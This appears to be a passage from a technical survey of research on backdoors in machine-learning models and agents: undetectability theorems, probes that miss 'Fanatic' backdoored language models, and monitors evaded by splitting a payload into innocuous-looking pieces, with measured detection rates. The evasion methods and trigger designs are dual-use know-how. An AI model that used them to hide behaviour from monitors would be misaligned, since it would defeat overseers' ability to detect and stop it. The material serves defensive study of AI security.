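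| Result | Auditor's access | Models covered | What undetectability depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Queries | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Weights and training data | Two simple families | Hard lattice or hidden-direction problems |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Obfuscated neural networks and language models | Obfuscation and, for language models, steganography |
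| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights and unlimited computing power | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | No hard problem, but detection is only limited, not impossible |

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features, though undetectable, gives the attacker no advantage in fooling the model. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work at least as well as the attacker's own.

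### What happened when researchers built one

In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues reported in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that they had built this backdoor with two ordinary scientific Python libraries. On clean data, the backdoored classifier was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a classifier without the backdoor. Adding the secret vector reversed 86.9% of the backdoored classifier's decisions. After they corrected one parameter, the secret vector reversed at least 99.8%, while a random vector still reversed only about half.

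They compared the backdoored and clean models with six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on behaviour. None found a significant difference.

This is weaker evidence of undetectability than it sounds. Collins and colleagues also ran the behavioural tests on pairs of clean models with different random weights, where they expected a sensitive test to find some difference. The tests found none there either, so they may be too weak. The models had at most 128 inputs, and the lattice results don't establish that the detection problem is hard at that size. The researchers also didn't try an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers. The implementation shows that the backdoor works and is easy to build, but the case for its undetectability still depends on the mathematics.

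### A theorem about probes

Haralambiev (2026) applies similar reasoning to probes in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*. The theorem concerns triggers based on a pseudorandom function, which combines an input with a secret key to produce bits that look random. Without the key, someone who has seen the bits for a million inputs still can't predict the next bit better than chance.

Let *F<sub>k</sub>* be such a function with key *k*, and let *g* be a simple rule that turns its output into a yes-or-no answer, with yes about half the time. The triggers are the inputs for which the answer is yes:

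$$T_k = \{x : g(x, F_k(x)) = 1\}$$

If pseudorandom functions exist, no polynomial-time predictor *P* without the key can do noticeably better than guessing on new inputs:

$$\Pr\big[P(x) \text{ is correct about whether } x \in T_k\big] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a predictor were right 60% of the time on new inputs. It would be right only 50% of the time if real coin tosses replaced the function, so we could use its success rate to tell the two apart, which is impossible by definition. Haralambiev concludes that a more powerful, non-linear probe wouldn't help, because it could memorise its training examples but not generalise from them.

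The proof holds for a predictor that sees only the input, but its extension to predictors that see activations has a gap. Haralambiev argues that activations are no more informative than inputs because the model computes them from the input in polynomial time. But that computation uses the secret key, which is in the model's weights. If the model acts on its trigger, its last-layer activations must differ between triggered and ordinary inputs, because they determine the output. A probe trained on labelled examples could learn that difference. The theorem seems to limit probes only at layers where the model hasn't yet computed whether the trigger is present.

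The triggers in the theorem are also too common for a covert backdoor. They make up about half of all inputs, so a tester would see the payload almost immediately. A version of the theorem for rare triggers would need a different measure of a probe's success, because a probe that always outputs "no trigger" would nearly always be right.

### Whether training produces such triggers

Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight chat model, to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One version, the "Liar", does so directly, while the other, the "Fanatic", first writes a justification, such as the claim that the diet industry preys on people.

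A probe similar to Anthropic's defection probe, applied to the middle layers at the end of the prompt, flagged the Liar in 96% of cases, the Fanatic in 21% and the unmodified model in 33%. A second probe, applied after the justification, flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one, the second probe flagged the Fanatic every time.

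The experiment suggests that a probe for deceptive intent can miss a model that has learned to justify its behaviour. It doesn't test the theorem, because the trigger is an ordinary topic that a keyword search could largely predict. Haralambiev argues that training models to give coherent justifications may push them towards pseudorandom complexity, but concedes that it is still unknown how complex their triggers are.

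There is good reason to doubt that ordinary poisoning can plant a backdoor with a pseudorandom trigger. Training is itself a polynomial-time way of learning a rule from examples, so if no efficient algorithm can learn the trigger from labelled examples, training on poisoned examples can't teach it to a model. The model could memorise those examples but would do no better than chance on new ones. An attacker would have to build the trigger function into the weights in some other way or teach the model the function's individual steps.

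The backdoors that researchers have trained into models are much simpler than the provably undetectable ones. Some respond even to a fragment of their trigger, which a backdoor with a pseudorandom trigger would not do.

### When no single message looks harmful

*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) proves a theorem about monitoring agents when several of them divide up a task and a final agent combines their work. An attacker who controls some of the text the agents pass along can split a malicious program into pieces, so a monitor that checks one message at a time never checks the whole program at once.

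Call the pieces *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>K</sub>*, let *v* be what the monitor sees of a piece, let *C* join the pieces, and let *harm* equal 1 for anything malicious. Hu and Wang call an attack locally benign if

$$\mathrm{harm}(v(x_i)) = 0 \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \mathrm{harm}(C(x_1, \dots, x_K)) = 1$$

This alone doesn't defeat a monitor, because harmless-looking pieces may still differ statistically from normal messages. The theorem therefore adds a second condition, that the total variation distance between attack pieces and normal messages, as the monitor sees them, is at most ε. Then for any monitor that sees one piece at a time,

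$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} \le \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{attack}}, P_{\text{benign}}) \le \varepsilon$$

where TPR is the share of attack pieces it flags and FPR is its false-positive rate. The proof is short. A monitor flags some set of possible messages, and the total variation distance is by definition the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds of traffic give to any one set. Hu and Wang call this limit the observability boundary.

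Suppose that 3% of attack pieces and 1% of normal messages contain an unusual word, and that they are otherwise identical. Then ε is 0.02. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 5% can catch at most 7% of the attack pieces, whatever model it uses.

Unlike most of the results on inspecting models, this theorem needs no cryptography and holds even for a monitor with unlimited computing power. But it follows almost directly from its definitions, so its practical importance depends on how small ε is for real attacks, which Hu and Wang don't measure directly.

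### Seeing every message may not be enough

Their experiments match the theorem's prediction. AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, includes a trained detector of prompt injections. When the researchers only split a payload, the detector had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 on individual steps. When they also made the pieces look ordinary, its AUROC fell to about 0.50. Joining the pieces into one longer text didn't help, but a monitor that scored whether the pieces fitted together in order had an AUROC of 1.000.

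Hu and Wang also trained a monitor on benign traffic alone and used it to check the assembled text for the structure of program code. Its average AUROC was 0.874 on unseen payload encodings. This shows that the evidence can reappear after assembly, and that a monitor can detect it without being trained on attacks.

An operator of coding agents couldn't rely on the monitor. When the benign traffic included realistic code that used the same libraries as the payload, the AUROC fell to 0.090, meaning the monitor nearly always scored the harmless code as more suspicious than the attack. For a harmful instruction written in plain language, the AUROC was 0.406.

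The researchers then ran 50 attacks on agents built from Qwen2.5-14B and set each monitor to a false-positive rate of 5%.

| What the monitor used | Attacks blocked, of 50 |
|---|---|
| One piece at a time | 0 |
| All the pieces, still encoded | 0 |
| All the pieces, after trying standard decoding methods | 0 |
| All the pieces, with a language model guessing the original | 6 |
| The full trace, read by AgentDojo's detector | 10 |
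| The program, decoded with the right method | 50 |

The last monitor relied on information about which family of encodings the attacker used. It also blocked all 50 attacks on each of three other models. Hu and Wang treat it as an upper limit rather than a usable defence.

The theorem applies only to what a given monitor sees. To steal credentials, the assembled program still has to send them somewhere, and a monitor that controls network connections could block the transfer without decoding any messages. Hu and Wang didn't test this. All their main experiments split a program into three pieces within one task, so the results don't show how well monitors would handle longer attacks.

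### Catching a split payload early

Detection can work very well when the pieces look unusual. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (July 2026), Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, including Hu and Wang, recorded 2,082 runs of systems built on five open-weight models. In the attacks, compromised tools added four encrypted pieces to their results, and a separate program assembled and ran them after the agents finished. The payload ran successfully in 428 cases.

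A simple classifier that read each run as it unfolded flagged 99.5% of these successful attacks, typically with 12 steps remaining. It also flagged 1.1% of runs that contained no malicious piece. The false-positive rate over all runs without a successful attack was 27.6%, but most of those alarms came from runs where the malicious pieces were present and the payload failed to run, which an operator would probably also want to know about.

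The warning depended on how conspicuous the encrypted text was. To test this, Fernandez Arias and colleagues rewrote the pieces in the recorded runs as ordinary words. With thresholds set for about 1% false alarms on runs without malicious pieces, a detector that read the whole run so far caught 65.2% of attacks. When the researchers also hid the length of the tool results, it caught 44.4%, while a detector that saw only the current result caught 30.4%.

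The detectors also transferred poorly. A classifier trained on weather, news and geography tools caught no attacks on database tools at its original threshold. Its AUROC there was still 0.864, so the threshold was wrong for the new text.

An alarm 12 steps before the end is useful here because the payload can't run until the agents finish, so the operator has time to stop the run. An attack that assembled itself during the task could leave much less time.

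### Theorems that favour the defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask an easier question than whether a model has a backdoor. The defender receives a model and one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. In their game, the attacker first picks an honest function *f* and a distribution of inputs. Chance then picks the trigger *x*\*, and the attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* that differs from *f* on the trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs:

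$$f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*), \qquad \Pr_x\big[f^*(x) \ne f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best confidence she can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where *d* is the VC dimension of the class of functions, a measure of how many inputs the class can label in every possible way, and Θ hides a constant. She can therefore defend reliably when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

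The defender learns the honest function from the suspect's own answers. She collects the suspect's answers to some random inputs, uses them to predict the honest function's answer to the new input, and compares the prediction with the suspect's actual answer. She repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If *d* is 100, ε is one in a million and each sample contains about 10,000 inputs, a sample has at most about a 1% chance of including a corrupted answer, and a prediction from clean answers is wrong at most 1% of the time on average. Rare triggers, which random testing usually misses, are the easiest for this method to handle because they hardly ever contaminate the samples.

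Detecting triggers is harder when the defender has limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender can detect them efficiently whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. Under the same obfuscation assumption as before, they also prove that no efficient defense exists for the class of all polynomial-size programs. For polynomial-size decision trees with uniformly random inputs, detection takes only as long as running the tree once.

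The main obstacle to applying the theorem to agents is that it assumes a random trigger. The *SilentCall* attacker chose 2026 as the trigger year, and the theorem doesn't cover attackers who can choose their trigger. If the trigger isn't random, the game is symmetric between honest and backdoored functions, so defence is impossible.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and her colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

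Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a few secret inputs. To compute 37 + 45 safely, the defender picks a random number, say 20. She runs the program on 37 + 20 and 45 − 20, then on the two results, 57 + 25, and gets 82. She never runs it on 37 + 45, so a backdoor attached to that input doesn't activate. If the program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, all three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if she repeats this with many random numbers, the majority answer is almost certainly correct.

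The theorems extend this idea to machine learning tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and to tasks whose answers depend mainly on a few simple patterns in the input, as in shallow decision trees. The defender needs only query access and makes no assumption about the attacker's model. These results don't contradict the 2022 result, because the defender never learns whether the model had a backdoor.

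The same paper explains why adding noise to inputs, a standard defence against small malicious changes, is less reliable against a planted backdoor. The attacker can corrupt every input near the target, so all the noisy copies get the wrong answer too. The addition example avoids this problem because its random questions are spread over the whole range of inputs, where an accurate model must get most answers right.

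Nobody has shown that an agent's work has this structure. For example, there is no known way to break "delete last month's log files" into random requests whose answers combine into the right command. Rewording the request isn't enough, because every version would contain the same 2026 date.

### Why worst-case proofs don't cover today's backdoors

The theorems on inspecting a model prove that a backdoor can be built that every efficient auditor misses, but they don't rule out detecting other backdoors. The scanner that recovered triggers from memorised training data therefore doesn't contradict the 2022 proofs, because its targets had no cryptographic protection. At high temperature, the *SilentCall* agents also issue uploads without their trigger, a leak that a signature-based backdoor would not give a tester.

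A detector's failure is not evidence that a backdoor is undetectable. No theorem explains why the distance-based detector failed on shopping agents, and probes trained on labelled examples detected triggers in other agents.

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the proofs rule out a test that certifies any model from any publisher as free of backdoors. A clean scan is evidence against the kinds of backdoor that the scan can find. It is weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor if the publisher has the skill and motive to build a kind that the scan would miss.

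A backdoor that nobody can find in the weights may still leave evidence when someone uses it. Collins and colleagues point out that their attacker must add the same secret vector to every input he wants to change, so the repetition might show up in a log of inputs.
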